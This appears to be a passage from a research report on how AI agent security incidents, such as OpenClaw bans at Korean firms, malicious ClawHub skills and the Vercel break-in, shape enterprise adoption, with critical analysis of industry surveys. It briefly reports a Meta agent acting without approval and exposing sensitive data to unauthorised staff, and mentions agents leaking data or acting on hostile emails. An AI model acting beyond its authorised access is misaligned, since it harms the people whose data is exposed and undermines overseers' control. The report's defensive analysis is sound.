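By 8 February, Kakao, Naver and Danggeun had told employees not to use OpenClaw at work, according to Seo's *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026). Kakao's notice covered its internal network and work devices, and a representative said the aim was to "protect the company's information assets". Naver and Danggeun were also reportedly blocking access. BizHankook's *'AI-Focused' Naver and Kakao* adds that Danggeun also blocked Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents.

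These restrictions appear to have been precautionary. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies the case as a hazard because the news article it is based on reported no actual harm. The entry is weak evidence, since an AI system wrote it and its summary also mentions "incidents of data exposure". But Kakao's statement doesn't mention a breach.

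Reports about Meta support a restriction on OpenClaw inside the company, but not necessarily a company-wide ban. Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears* describes a ban on using OpenClaw on company devices at Meta and other technology companies. It retells a Wired report in which the order at Meta came from one executive. An executive can forbid a tool to some employees without the company adopting a policy. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* lists Meta among the companies that banned OpenClaw, and Sergey (2026), in *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, writes that Meta, Google and Naver all banned it from their corporate networks, but neither mentions that the order at Meta came from one executive.

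On 5 February, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that a badly configured OpenClaw could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. According to BizHankook, the ministry did not ban the agent. It recommended that organisations check whether their installations were reachable from the public internet, and strengthen logins and access controls.

### Was the agent or its marketplace the problem?

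The Korean restrictions came about a week after Koi disclosed the ClawHavoc campaign, so it would be easy to conclude that malicious skills caused them. The reasons in the Korean press point mainly to the agent itself. BizHankook attributes the decision to a judgement that existing security systems could not control an agent with access to internal systems and data. Asia Business Daily's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* likewise emphasises that OpenClaw needs broad access to be useful, and may handle trade secrets or personal information as it works. ("Opeunkeullo" is the Korean pronunciation of OpenClaw.)

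BizHankook also cites a report by Cisco, which sells network security products, that installing outside skills without checking them could make supply-chain attacks more likely. In the same report, Cisco called OpenClaw close to a security "nightmare" because of its access to the computer.

The two fears call for different controls. A company that feared only malicious skills could have blocked ClawHub and allowed OpenClaw with skills it had reviewed. That would do little about an agent that reads a hostile email or deletes the wrong files. The malware checks ClawHub added later in February therefore did not address the main reason Kakao had given.

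However, companies may not have been able to separate the risk of the agent from the risk of its skills. OpenClaw runs on the employee's own computer, where the employee can add skills, so a company that could not control those installations might ban the agent to keep the skills out. The restrictions were probably a response to both risks, but the public statements do not show how much ClawHavoc contributed.

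### What Naver, Kakao and Meta did next

Naver still uses agents. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that Naver had recently deployed Claude Code across its entire engineering organisation, with thousands of engineers using it. Claude Code can also run commands, change files and load outside tools, so it carries many of the same risks. As the supplier, Anthropic benefits from publicising a large customer, and its announcement does not describe the controls Naver uses.

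This resembles the "different agent" row in the table. Naver kept much of the benefit of agents by using a product from a supplier it could hold to a contract. A study that counted Naver's February restriction on OpenClaw as a decision to avoid agents would have been wrong within four months.

Kakao later connected OpenClaw to PlayMCP, its public platform for MCP servers. DigitalToday reports that OpenClaw users can use the platform's tools, which include Kakao's calendar, maps and music services and about 200 MCP servers from outside developers. Users connect OpenClaw by pasting in a one-time token that expires after 10 minutes, and they can disconnect it at any time in the platform's settings.

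The PlayMCP link that Kakao offers to the public is not evidence that the company lifted its restriction on OpenClaw on employees' computers, because the two uses carry different risks. A customer who connects a personal calendar puts their own data at risk, while an employee who runs OpenClaw on a work laptop may expose Kakao's internal systems.

Meta moved towards agents it could control. The Next Web (2026) reported in March that employees were using MyClaw, an in-house agent with access to internal files and chat logs, and Second Brain, an assistant built on Claude. Meta's chief financial officer credited AI coding agents with most of a 30% rise in output per engineer since the start of 2025. If that figure is even roughly right, Meta benefits so much from agents that a moderate increase in risk would not make it stop using them.

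Gizmodo reported that Meta had also tried to buy OpenClaw, and later that it was developing a similar agent called Hatch. Meta planned to test Hatch internally first and had built closed imitations of sites such as Reddit and DoorDash, where the agent could practise without spending anyone's money.

Amazon, by comparison, restricts third-party AI coding tools without a specific incident having prompted it. Its engineers need formal approval to use these tools for production code, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*, and the company steers engineers towards its own assistant, Kiro. The policy reduces risk, but it also promotes an Amazon product. Meta's motives are similarly mixed, so a company's preference for an in-house agent is weak evidence of how much it fears outside ones.

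### Business versions of OpenClaw

Company restrictions also gave developers a reason to make OpenClaw safer. By late March 2026, several companies were announcing additions to OpenClaw or rival products, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026).

Nvidia's NemoClaw adds security features to OpenClaw instead of replacing it. It runs each agent inside a sandbox, as VentureBeat explains, and includes models that can run on a company's own hardware. Its privacy router lets the agent use more capable online models when it needs them, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw*.

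Red Hat, an open-source software company, made OpenClaw available in its Developer Sandbox, where thousands of people try out software on shared computers. Red Hat found OpenClaw easy to run but harder to run safely, because the agent needs access to the system that manages those computers to be useful. Each user therefore gets a separate area (Red Hat, 2026).

OpenClaw's own developers made larger changes in version 2.0, released at the end of August. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) lists stronger sandboxing, permissions based on a user's role, approval controls, better handling of passwords and keys, and auditing. For example, a user with limited access can request administrator privileges, but an administrator has to approve the request. Franzen concludes that OpenClaw now has many of the protections whose absence led others to build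 safer rivals, though not all of them are on by default. A company that installs it without changing the settings may therefore get less protection than it expects.

On 29 September the project announced a separate business version, which companies can run on their own infrastructure for free. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) describes it as ready for internal pilots, with a full release planned for later in the year. The business version separates trusted from untrusted work and lets companies choose a different model or sandbox.

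Lin also makes the broadest claim about how security affected OpenClaw's adoption. Lin says that almost a year after OpenClaw's launch, companies made only limited use of agents that run continuously, and that IT departments in most organisations banned platforms like OpenClaw by default. Based on feedback from organisations, Lin attributes this to the lack of a common standard for security and governance. The claim comes from a launch announcement for a product meant to solve that problem, and Lin gives no count of organisations. Still, OpenClaw's own project described adoption as limited, which is notable because software projects usually prefer to advertise their popularity.

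The first named pilots are at Red Hat and OpenAI. According to Watt (2026), in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation*, the product began at OpenAI, Red Hat and Nvidia later joined its development, and Red Hat also sponsors the foundation. OpenAI already runs OpenClaw agents with full access to code and plug-ins. One OpenAI engineer describes an agent that traces reported faults, writes a fix and merges it into the company's software. These pilots show that large companies can find a use for the agent under controlled conditions, but not that a bank or hospital with no connection to the project would make the same decision.

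### Responses to the break-in at Vercel

The Korean companies acted before reporting any harm. Vercel responded to a theft in which an attacker used an employee's connection to Context.ai to reach customers' stored credentials.

Vercel brought in Google's Mandiant and other security firms and notified law enforcement. On 19 April 2026, the day of its first public notice, it also published the identifier of Context.ai's compromised Google application, which let administrators at other companies search for it in their own accounts. The compromise potentially affected hundreds of Context.ai users across many organisations.

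By 20 April, Vercel had released updates that gave environment variables safer defaults, let teams see all their variables in one place and made activity logs easier to search. The full repairs took about six months.

These measures fit the "stronger controls" row of the table. Vercel kept its main service and made a repeat less likely. Its public notices give no figures for lost customers or revenue, so they don't show whether the incident reduced demand.

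Customers also had less reason to leave than the seriousness of the theft might suggest, because they had to replace the exposed credentials whether they stayed or left. The decision depended on future losses, so leaving made sense only if another host was likely to be safer by enough to justify moving.

Meta faced a similar choice in March, when an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw caused a security alert. A software engineer had used the agent to analyse a technical question. According to Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, the agent acted without approval, and sensitive company and user data became visible to employees who were not authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". Later reports about Hatch show that Meta continued to develop agents, but not whether it first restricted the agent involved.

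Replacing an outside agent with an internal one removes the risk of a malicious outside developer, because the company can choose the agent's code and permissions. But the Meta incident shows that an internal agent can still act without authorization, and it may have access to far more confidential data than an employee would give an outside agent.

### Why usage trends do not settle the question

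If security incidents deter companies, use of the affected agents should be lower than it would have been without the incidents, but nobody can observe what that level would have been.

An incident can reduce demand for an agent even if more companies use it afterwards. Suppose 1,000 companies use an agent before an incident and 1,500 use it six months later. If 2,000 would have used it by then without the incident, the supplier has 500 fewer customers because of it. Use can also fall after an incident for unrelated reasons, so a fall does not by itself show that the incident did harm.

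Public evidence about OpenClaw's use is also mixed. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reported that use continued to grow despite the warnings, but gave no figures. Citing Google search trends, Franzen reports that interest was well below its March peak by the end of August. This is weak evidence about use, because people may search less for a product once they have installed it.

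OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* measures activity more directly. OpenRouter is a service that lets software send requests to many different AI models. Its page lists 10.5 trillion tokens for OpenClaw and places it ninth in the daily ranking of applications. OpenClaw still has many users, but the figure combines hobbyists with companies and leaves out anyone who pays a model's developer directly. A few agents that run all day can also use more tokens than thousands of people who try OpenClaw once.

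Price is another possible reason for a decline. In early April, Anthropic stopped letting people use flat-rate Claude subscriptions to power outside agents such as OpenClaw, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). They could still use Claude but had to pay by usage, which could cost much more for an agent that works continuously. The blog post *OpenClaw Rise and Fall* attributes OpenClaw's decline mostly to the price change, and also to unreliable performance on multi-step tasks.

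The order of events gives some support to this explanation. Public interest peaked in March, so the security news of early February evidently did not stop its rise at first. But search trends mostly reflect individuals, so companies could have been blocking OpenClaw throughout that period without much effect on total searches.

Companies have also limited their use of agents for reasons unrelated to security. The Information reports that AT&T restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot and that Meta limited spending on AI services as costs rose. Uber and Walmart capped employees' use of AI coding tools. A drop in use at any of these companies after a security incident could easily be the result of a budget decision.

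A better test would compare companies that an incident affected with similar companies that it did not, before and after. The numbers here are invented:

| Companies using agents | Before the incident | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier had an incident | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Supplier had no incident | 40% | 60% | +20 points |

Use grew in both groups, but by 10 points less among the affected companies. That difference is an estimate of the incident's effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the incident. Data from several months before the incident would help check this assumption.

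If companies in the second group also became more cautious after ClawHavoc, the comparison would miss the part of the effect that both groups shared. If companies switched products, as Naver did, the switch would appear as a loss in a study of OpenClaw alone but might not change the total in a study of all agents.

Weekly data from companies could help to separate the effects of security and price on OpenClaw use. A reaction to ClawHavoc should begin in February, whichever model companies paid for. A reaction to Anthropic's change should begin in April, mainly among users who had relied on flat-rate Claude subscriptions.

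The data would also need to include what each agent was allowed to do. A company that keeps its agent but removes its access to email after an incident counts as a user both before and after, even though the incident changed how it uses the agent. The decision rule often favours such partial changes, so a simple count of users would probably understate the effect of incidents.

### Whether bans work or hide the problem

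The case for a ban is strongest when a company cannot tell whether its controls are working. According to BizHankook, Cisco warned in its report that an agent with broad access could leak data through channels that existing security software struggles to detect. In that case, the company in the opening example could not know whether its $200,000 of controls had cut the chance of loss from 8% to 3%. A ban avoids that uncertainty, and it is quick to introduce and easy to reverse once a safer version of the agent appears.

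In early 2026, Microsoft's AI safety team judged the AI agent OpenClaw too vulnerable for business use, according to Asia Business Daily. In the same article, Kim Sunghoon, chief executive of the Korean AI company Upstage, argued that people should be cautious but "test and build as much as we can". The two positions are compatible if the testing is done on a separate computer with no company data or accounts.

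Others argue that employees will use the agent anyway. Sergey, writing for the security company Adversa AI, compares OpenClaw with ChatGPT, which some companies banned about three years earlier but employees still tried to use, directly or through other services. LeMagIT's guide *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI* also warns security chiefs that adoption by employees may be inevitable whether or not they approve it. Adversa AI has a commercial interest in companies securing agents instead of banning them, and the comparison with ChatGPT does not show how many people would secretly use OpenClaw.

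The wording of a ban affects how much it can prevent. Kakao's notice, for example, did not cover an employee who ran OpenClaw on a personal laptop at home and gave it a work document.

Banning an agent can increase total risk if enough employees keep using it secretly and secret use is dangerous enough. If 100 employees would use the agent without a ban and 20 would use it secretly under one, the ban lowers total risk as long as each secret user is less than five times as dangerous as an ordinary one.

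That calculation compares a ban with having no rule at all. A company could instead allow the agent with controls that cut each user's risk by 60%. The 100 approved users would then carry as much risk as 40 uncontrolled ones, so a ban would be riskier if each of the 20 secret users posed more than twice the risk of an uncontrolled user. Approved use would also keep the agent's benefits, so it could be the better choice even below that threshold.

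An approved alternative can reduce hidden use of unapproved tools, but only if it is good enough for the work. Naver's engineers have less reason to install OpenClaw for coding now that they have Claude Code. Amazon's engineers still objected to the limits on Claude Code even though the company offered them Kiro.

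## What surveys say about security as a reason to hold back

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that security concerns often slow companies' use of agents but seldom lead companies to reject agents altogether. These surveys cover far more companies than the few whose responses to incidents are public. However, the results depend heavily on who responds and which answers they can choose from, and most sponsors sell products that address the problems the surveys report.

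### How many companies reject agents over security

Ponemon Institute's *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026) includes its full questionnaire, so readers can check what each percentage means. Ponemon, a research firm, surveyed 1,878 IT and IT security practitioners in November 2025. OpenText, a software company, sponsored the survey.

Of the respondents, 15% said their organisation had fully adopted "agentic AI", the industry's term for agents, and 23% said theirs had partly adopted it. News reports quote the total, 38%. Another 43% planned to adopt agents, and 19% had no plans to.

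Only the 19% with no plans were then asked why. They had to choose two of six reasons, and 43% of them chose a lack of proper risk and security controls. As a share of the whole sample, that is:

0.19 × 0.43 = 0.08, or 8%

Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports that 43% of all respondents said their organisation lacked proper controls, about five times the correct figure.

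Security's lead over the other reasons was also modest. Complex system integration received 38%, data quality problems 33% and high costs 32%. If all six reasons had been equally popular, each would have received 33%.

But 8% may understate the effect of security concerns. Respondents who planned to adopt agents in the future skipped the question about reasons, so the survey cannot show how many were waiting for better security. The survey also excluded anyone whose organisation had no plans to use any kind of AI, so it missed companies that had rejected AI. Only 3.3% of the people Ponemon approached are in the final sample.

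The results also depend on which answers a survey offers. In Ponemon's question about agents, a lack of in-house expertise came last, at 26%, but it came first in a similar question about generative AI, at 55%. Part of the difference may be real, but the generative AI question offered only four reasons, and a lack of security controls was not one of them.

### Four ways of holding back

A company that holds back because of security may decide against using agents, delay adopting them, limit what they can do, or add a review step. Surveys often group these choices together, although their consequences for the company are very different.

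According to Apono (2026), 98% of cybersecurity leaders are slowing the adoption of agents. Apono sells software that controls access to company systems. Its figure comes from a December 2025 survey of 250 senior security professionals at organisations with at least 250 employees. Mitchell (2026), in *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*, gives the two answers behind it:

- 77% reported moderate slowdowns or additional scrutiny.
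- 21% reported significant delays or reduced scope.

The 98% could therefore include a company that added one approval meeting and still finished on time. The 21%, or about 53 people, is better evidence of a serious effect, although it still combines delay with narrower use. Neither answer means a company rejected agents, and Apono's own report says organisations are not rejecting them.

In a survey by the consultancy KPMG, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 43% of businesses had identified high-risk uses in which they would not let agents act autonomously. Nearly 60% planned to have employees validate each of an agent's outputs.

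| Outcome | Closest survey result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Not adopting | About 8% of Ponemon's sample had no plans for agents and named a lack of controls | Why others planned to adopt agents only later |
| Delaying | 21% of Apono's respondents reported significant delays or reduced scope | How many had a delay, and how long it lasted |
| Narrowing scope | 43% of businesses in KPMG's survey ruled out autonomous action in some high-risk uses | Whether they would otherwise have allowed it |
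| Adding review | Nearly 60% of businesses in KPMG's survey planned to validate every output | Whether they carried out the plan |

Companies can also make demands of their suppliers. Okta's *Survey* covered 150 buyers of business software, and 98% said they would consider agent controls to some degree when renewing contracts. Only 17% called such controls a "significant requirement" for their most expensive applications, while 59% said the controls would have a strong positive influence on their decision and 22% a moderate one. Okta sells such controls. The results suggest that most buyers would prefer a supplier that offers them but would not necessarily refuse one that doesn't.

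Business executives describe the pace of deployment very differently from Apono's security professionals. In Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), 90% of the 804 executives surveyed at large companies said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. Both groups could be right, because a review can slow a project without keeping up with it. The two groups also have different responsibilities. A security chief sees the projects submitted for review, while a business executive may also know about those that went ahead without one.

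### Why reported incident rates vary so much

In the most widely cited surveys, between about 47% and 98% of companies, depending on the survey, said their agents had already caused trouble. One smaller survey found a much lower rate.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 47% of organisations had had a security incident involving an agent, based on a survey commissioned by Zenity, which sells security software for agents. Six days later, the same industry association published a different survey that found a rate of 65% (Cloud Security Alliance (2026)).

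NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports the lowest rate, one in five. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* and a report by the security company Check Point, described by TechInformed, give higher figures. Gravitee (2026), a company that sells software for managing agents, reports 88%. The Economist Enterprise survey, supported by the data-protection company Rubrik, reports the highest rate, 98%.

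| Survey | Respondents and date | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | 160 security leaders, August to September 2025 | A breach related to an agent | About 20% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | Organisations, published 15 April 2026 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Check Point | 1,042 security and IT professionals, early 2026 | A confirmed security incident related to any kind of AI | 54% |
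| Okta | Executives | An AI incident or a close call | 58% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, second survey | Organisations, published 21 April 2026 | An incident related to an agent in the past year | 65% |
| Gravitee | 750 technology executives in the US and UK, December 2025 | A security or privacy incident related to an agent, experienced or suspected, in the past year | 88% |
| Economist Enterprise | 804 executives at large companies that already run agents, December 2025 to January 2026 | A disruptive incident related to an agent, at any time | 98% |

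Differing definitions probably explain much of the range. In Check Point's survey, 54% had confirmed an incident and another 24% suspected one but lacked the records to confirm it. Counting both would raise the rate to 78%. Economist Enterprise counted "disruptive" incidents, which may not involve a security breach, such as an agent cancelling the wrong orders.

The reported incident rate also depends on which companies a survey includes. If 60 of 100 companies run agents and 45 of those 60 have had an incident, the rate is 45% of all companies but 75% of those with agents. Economist Enterprise surveyed only companies with agents in live use, all with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Companies that large probably run more agents than smaller ones do, which makes at least one incident more likely.

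A longer period also raises the rate. If a company has a 5% chance of an incident each month, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one is:

- over 12 months: 1 − 0.95^12 = 46%
- over 24 months: 1 − 0.95^24 = 71%

Economist Enterprise asked about incidents at any time, while Gravitee and the Cloud Security Alliance asked about the past year. The real effect is probably smaller than in this example, because many companies have used agents for less than two years.

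Answers can also depend on the respondent's job. When Ponemon asked whether organisations had tools or processes for responding to threats such as prompt injection, 65% of supervisors and more senior staff said yes, compared with 35% of technicians and other staff. The two groups did not necessarily work at the same organisations, but a gap that large suggests that surveys of executives and engineers could produce very different results for similar companies.

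The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys are harder to reconcile. Both asked about agents and the past year, so the 18-point gap must come from something else, such as the sample or the exact wording. Since even similar surveys from one organisation can differ this much, a company should not treat any of these rates as its own probability of an incident.

### Where the 88% figure comes from

The claim that 88% of companies have had a security incident with an AI agent comes from Gravitee's survey. The polling firm Opinion Matters conducted it in December 2025, questioning 750 chief information officers, chief technology officers and other senior technology managers at companies with at least 250 employees. Of these, 500 were in the United States and 250 in the United Kingdom.

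Gravitee reported that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident related to an agent. This claim is weaker than the version people usually repeat, because a suspected incident may turn out to be nothing and a privacy incident can occur without an attacker.

Gravitee's own March press release, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), states that more than 90% of healthcare organisations "have experienced" an incident, and that over 80% of firms across all major industries are reporting breaches and data leaks. It does not mention that some of the incidents were only suspected.

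Check Point's results allow a rough guess at how much this matters. In its survey, 54 of every 78 organisations with a confirmed or suspected incident had confirmed it. If the same proportion applied to Gravitee's respondents, the confirmed rate would be:

88% × 54 ÷ 78 = 61%

That is close to the rates from Okta and the second Cloud Security Alliance survey, but it is only a guess because Check Point counted incidents involving all kinds of AI.

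Ponemon's survey is another reason to be cautious about Gravitee's figure. It found that 87% of organisations had a security incident of any kind in the past year, including phishing, ransomware and stolen laptops. Gravitee's figure is as high for agents alone. The samples differ, so this does not prove Gravitee wrong, but it suggests that Gravitee's respondents understood "incident" very broadly.

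In the Economist Enterprise survey, 88% of respondents believed that agents introduce new types of risk that existing controls were not designed to manage. This figure measures opinion about risk and is unrelated to Gravitee's incident rate, which is also 88%.

### What Eurostat's figures measure

In official EU statistics, the most commonly cited barrier is instead a lack of expertise. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveyed about 157,000 companies with at least ten employees in 2025, according to AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026). Among companies that had considered AI but did not use it, 70.3% cited a lack of relevant expertise, 53.6% cited uncertainty about the legal consequences, and 52.7% cited privacy and data protection.

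These percentages cover only companies that considered AI and decided against it. Those companies make up just 11.1% of the companies in Eurostat's survey, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce. About 20% already used AI. The remaining 69% or so had never considered it, and Eurostat has no reasons from them.

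Dividing by all companies instead makes every barrier look much smaller:

11.1% × 0.703 = 7.8%

The figure drops from 70.3% to 7.8% because the two percentages are calculated from different groups of companies, not because opinions changed. Both are correct, but the 70.3% does not mean that 70% of European companies avoid AI because they lack expertise.

In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute gives percentages of all companies of a given size. The table compares these percentages for large companies, which have at least 250 employees, and companies of all sizes. The middle column is calculated from the 11.1% above, and all the numbers are rounded.

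| Reason for not using AI | Companies that considered AI but did not use it | All companies | All large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70% | 8% | 10% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 54% | 6% | 8% |
| Privacy and data protection | 53% | 6% | 9% |
| High costs | 38% | 4% | 6% |
| AI not useful to the company | 18% | 2% | 2% |

Privacy is a more important barrier for large companies, which cite it about 90% as often as a lack of expertise, compared with 75% for companies of all sizes. Respondents to agent surveys mostly work at larger companies, and 53% of Ponemon's worked at organisations with more than 5,000 employees. Company size may therefore explain part of the difference between Eurostat's ranking and those in the agent surveys.

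Eurostat's figures also don't show how security ranks against the other barriers, because the eight reasons in Markeviciute's account include privacy, ethics and incompatible software, but not cyberattacks. A company that feared a hijacked agent might have chosen privacy or legal uncertainty because nothing else fitted. But many companies that chose those answers may have been thinking of data protection law, which would concern them even without a threat of attack.

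The survey also covers AI in general. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) lists the technologies that counted as AI in 2021, from speech recognition and image processing to self-driving vehicles. One category, software that automates workflows, could include some agents, but the survey would have counted a company that decided against a camera system for inspecting products the same way as one that decided against an agent.

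Concern about privacy may be growing. Among companies that had considered AI, the share citing privacy as a reason to hold back rose from 48.8% in 2024 to 52.7% in 2025, while the share citing a lack of expertise barely changed. Two years of data are not enough to establish a trend, and the rise could have many causes besides agents.

A study of euro-area firms' use of AI in general also found that a lack of relevant skills was the most common barrier for companies that use little or no AI, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems (Cyprus Mail, *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*, 2026).

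### Surveys that ask about agents

More recent official surveys also measure AI as a whole, without separating agents from other AI. In Germany, 37% of all companies and 73% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI in 2026 (Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*). The US Census Bureau found that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026 (Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*).

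*Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers more than 2,000 small and medium-sized businesses in 12 countries. Most used off-the-shelf AI products, and some were experimenting with agents. Time, maintenance costs and skills gaps held back their use of digital tools in general. The sample is not representative, so the results cannot show how common these barriers are among all small businesses.

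The consultancies KPMG and McKinsey have both asked about agents directly. McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly two-thirds named security and risk concerns as a barrier to scaling agents, according to State of AI, a website that summarises industry research. This was the most common answer, ahead of regulatory uncertainty and technical limitations.

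McKinsey's and Eurostat's results could both be true. Eurostat asked companies that did not use AI why they had not started, while McKinsey asked what prevented companies from expanding their use of agents. A company without anyone who can set up an agent may never reach a security review. Once it has the staff and a successful trial, it may connect the agent to customer records, which makes security a more pressing concern.

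### Stated concern and actual use

Companies can worry about agents and still use more of them. In *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, by Darktrace, another security company, 92% of security leaders were concerned about the security implications of agents. Yet the share of large enterprises scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, according to McKinsey figures in ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*.

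Records of what companies run are better evidence of use than surveys, because they do not depend on what respondents know or are willing to admit. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, analysed anonymised records from more than 20,000 organisations and found that the use of systems with several agents had accelerated sharply (Greenberg, *AI Agents Are Transforming Enterprise AI Adoption*). The security company Orca used data from more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026 and found that more than half ran AI in production (Woo, 2026, *2026 State of AI Security*).

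These organisations are customers of Databricks and Orca, so they probably use more AI than the average company. As with OpenClaw, use can rise even if security concerns have substantially delayed adoption. But rising use makes it less likely that most worried companies refuse to use agents at all.

Survey estimates of adoption also vary widely. Ponemon found that 38% of organisations had adopted agents at least partly, while Check Point found that 64% had them in pilot or production. In McKinsey's survey, about two in ten respondents said their organisation was scaling agents across the business. A company testing one agent in one department would count in Check Point's figure but not in McKinsey's. If security concerns kept the company at that stage, the effect would not show up in Check Point's figure.

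### Why the surveys cannot isolate third-party tools

Together, the surveys indicate that security concerns commonly lead companies to add review and restrict what agents may do. Security concerns cause serious delays at fewer companies, perhaps around a fifth if Apono's sample is typical, and that figure includes companies that only reduced an agent's scope. Outright rejection over security appears to be even less common.

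None of these results shows how much of the caution is due to third-party tools. Apono asked about "security and data concerns", which could also include worries that an agent might delete files by mistake or that a model's developer might keep confidential data. Ponemon's "lack of proper risk and security controls" is just as broad. A company could choose either answer even if it wrote every tool its agents use.

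In Check Point's survey, 19% of organisations blocked external AI tools outright. These tools are AI services that employees use, such as chatbot websites, so the figure does not show how many organisations ban MCP servers. According to Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security’s State of AI and API security report* (2026), the report by Salt Security, which sells API security software, covers how well companies can see their agents' interactions with MCP servers. Poor visibility might be a reason to hold back, but measuring it does not show whether any company did so.

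The incident rates have the same limitation. The incidents in Check Point's survey included unauthorised use of AI by employees (41%), attacks that used AI-generated content such as phishing messages (37%), and leaks of sensitive data to or through AI services (32%). A company with no agents can still receive a phishing message written with AI. Even when an agent is involved, shared credentials can make it hard to tell which agent acted, let alone which tool caused the problem.

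Many of the surveys were also too early to capture reactions to the best-known attacks on agent tools. Ponemon, Apono, Gravitee, Economist Enterprise and McKinsey finished collecting answers by the end of January 2026. Koi disclosed the ClawHavoc campaign on 1 February, and the Vercel break-in and Plugin4Shell became public later in the year. The caution in those five surveys could still partly reflect earlier events such as the Drift thefts.

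A survey could measure the effect of third-party tools with an experiment. Researchers would describe the same agent to two randomly chosen groups of companies and ask whether they would approve it for a particular task. They would tell one group that the agent's maker had written all its tools, and the other that outside developers had written some of them. If 70% of the first group and 55% of the second approved the agent, the estimated effect of third-party tools would be a 15-percentage-point drop in stated willingness to deploy. Researchers would still need to check whether companies act on their answers.

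## What earlier plug-in ecosystems suggest

Outside developers have written add-ons for popular software for more than twenty years, so older ecosystems have a much longer security record than agent tools. The most useful comparisons are extensions for the Chrome browser, code packages on npm and PyPI (the main public registry for the Python language), plug-ins for the website software WordPress, and skills for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. There is detailed evidence about attacks and controls in these ecosystems, but much less about whether people stopped using add-ons after an attack.

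### How malicious Chrome extensions passed review

A browser extension is a small program that adds a function to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or checking grammar. Chrome has supported extensions since January 2010. Each extension has a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the extension needs, and Chrome enforces that list. The permissions can be broad. For example, an extension allowed to read every page its user opens can read the user's webmail.

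Google reviews extensions before they appear in the Chrome Web Store, and its early results were encouraging. Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues reported in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* that Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions over three years, nearly 10% of all those submitted. It removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation, and fewer than 100 escaped immediate detection. But one missed extension can reach many people. *Hulk* (2014) describes an analysis of 48,000 extensions that found a malicious one with 5.5 million users.

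In May 2014 Google also stopped Windows users from installing extensions from anywhere except the store. According to the security company Deep Instinct (2020), Google credited this rule with a 75% fall in support requests about unwanted extensions over the following year. Support requests are a poor measure of malware, since many victims notice nothing, but the rule closed the easiest way around the store's review.

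Outside researchers later found that malware that got through could stay for a long time. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) covers 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, they had stayed in the store for 380 days after their last update. One, called TeleApp, had stayed for eight and a half years. The extensions had a combined 280 million users, counting a person once for each extension they installed. The most popular quarter of the extensions accounted for at least 85% of those users, so removing popular malware faster would have made the most difference.

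These results don't necessarily contradict Google's. Hsu and colleagues used an archive that recorded the store once a day, so it would usually miss an extension that Google removed within 25 minutes. Their average therefore leaves out most of the malware that Google caught quickly, which Jagpal and colleagues included.

The 380 days are only a rough measure of how long users were in danger. An extension may have been harmful before its last update, which is why Hsu and colleagues treat the figure as a minimum. But under the older rules an extension could load new code from its developer's server, so some may have become harmful long after their last update.

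Google's reviewers also seem to have made little use of what they already knew. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez, 2024) found that 86% of rule-breaking extensions were extremely similar to ones Google had already vetted. Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot tools with the same background code. Google removed three of them for breaking its rules, one each in January, February and March 2023, although none of the three had changed in that time. Comparing the tools' code in January would have flagged all nine.

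Code that resembles a malicious extension's is a reason to look again, but it does not prove harm. In one group of extensions with identical code, some were malicious and others were harmless because they lacked the permissions that the malicious part needed. An update that added those permissions could have made the harmless ones dangerous too.

Antivirus engines detected only 1% of the extensions that Google had flagged as malware, according to Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez. This low rate may partly reflect different definitions of malware, since an extension that replaces a user's search page may break Google's rules without resembling ordinary malware. It is still a warning for ClawHub, which relies partly on VirusTotal's antivirus engines.

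### What permissions could and could not prevent

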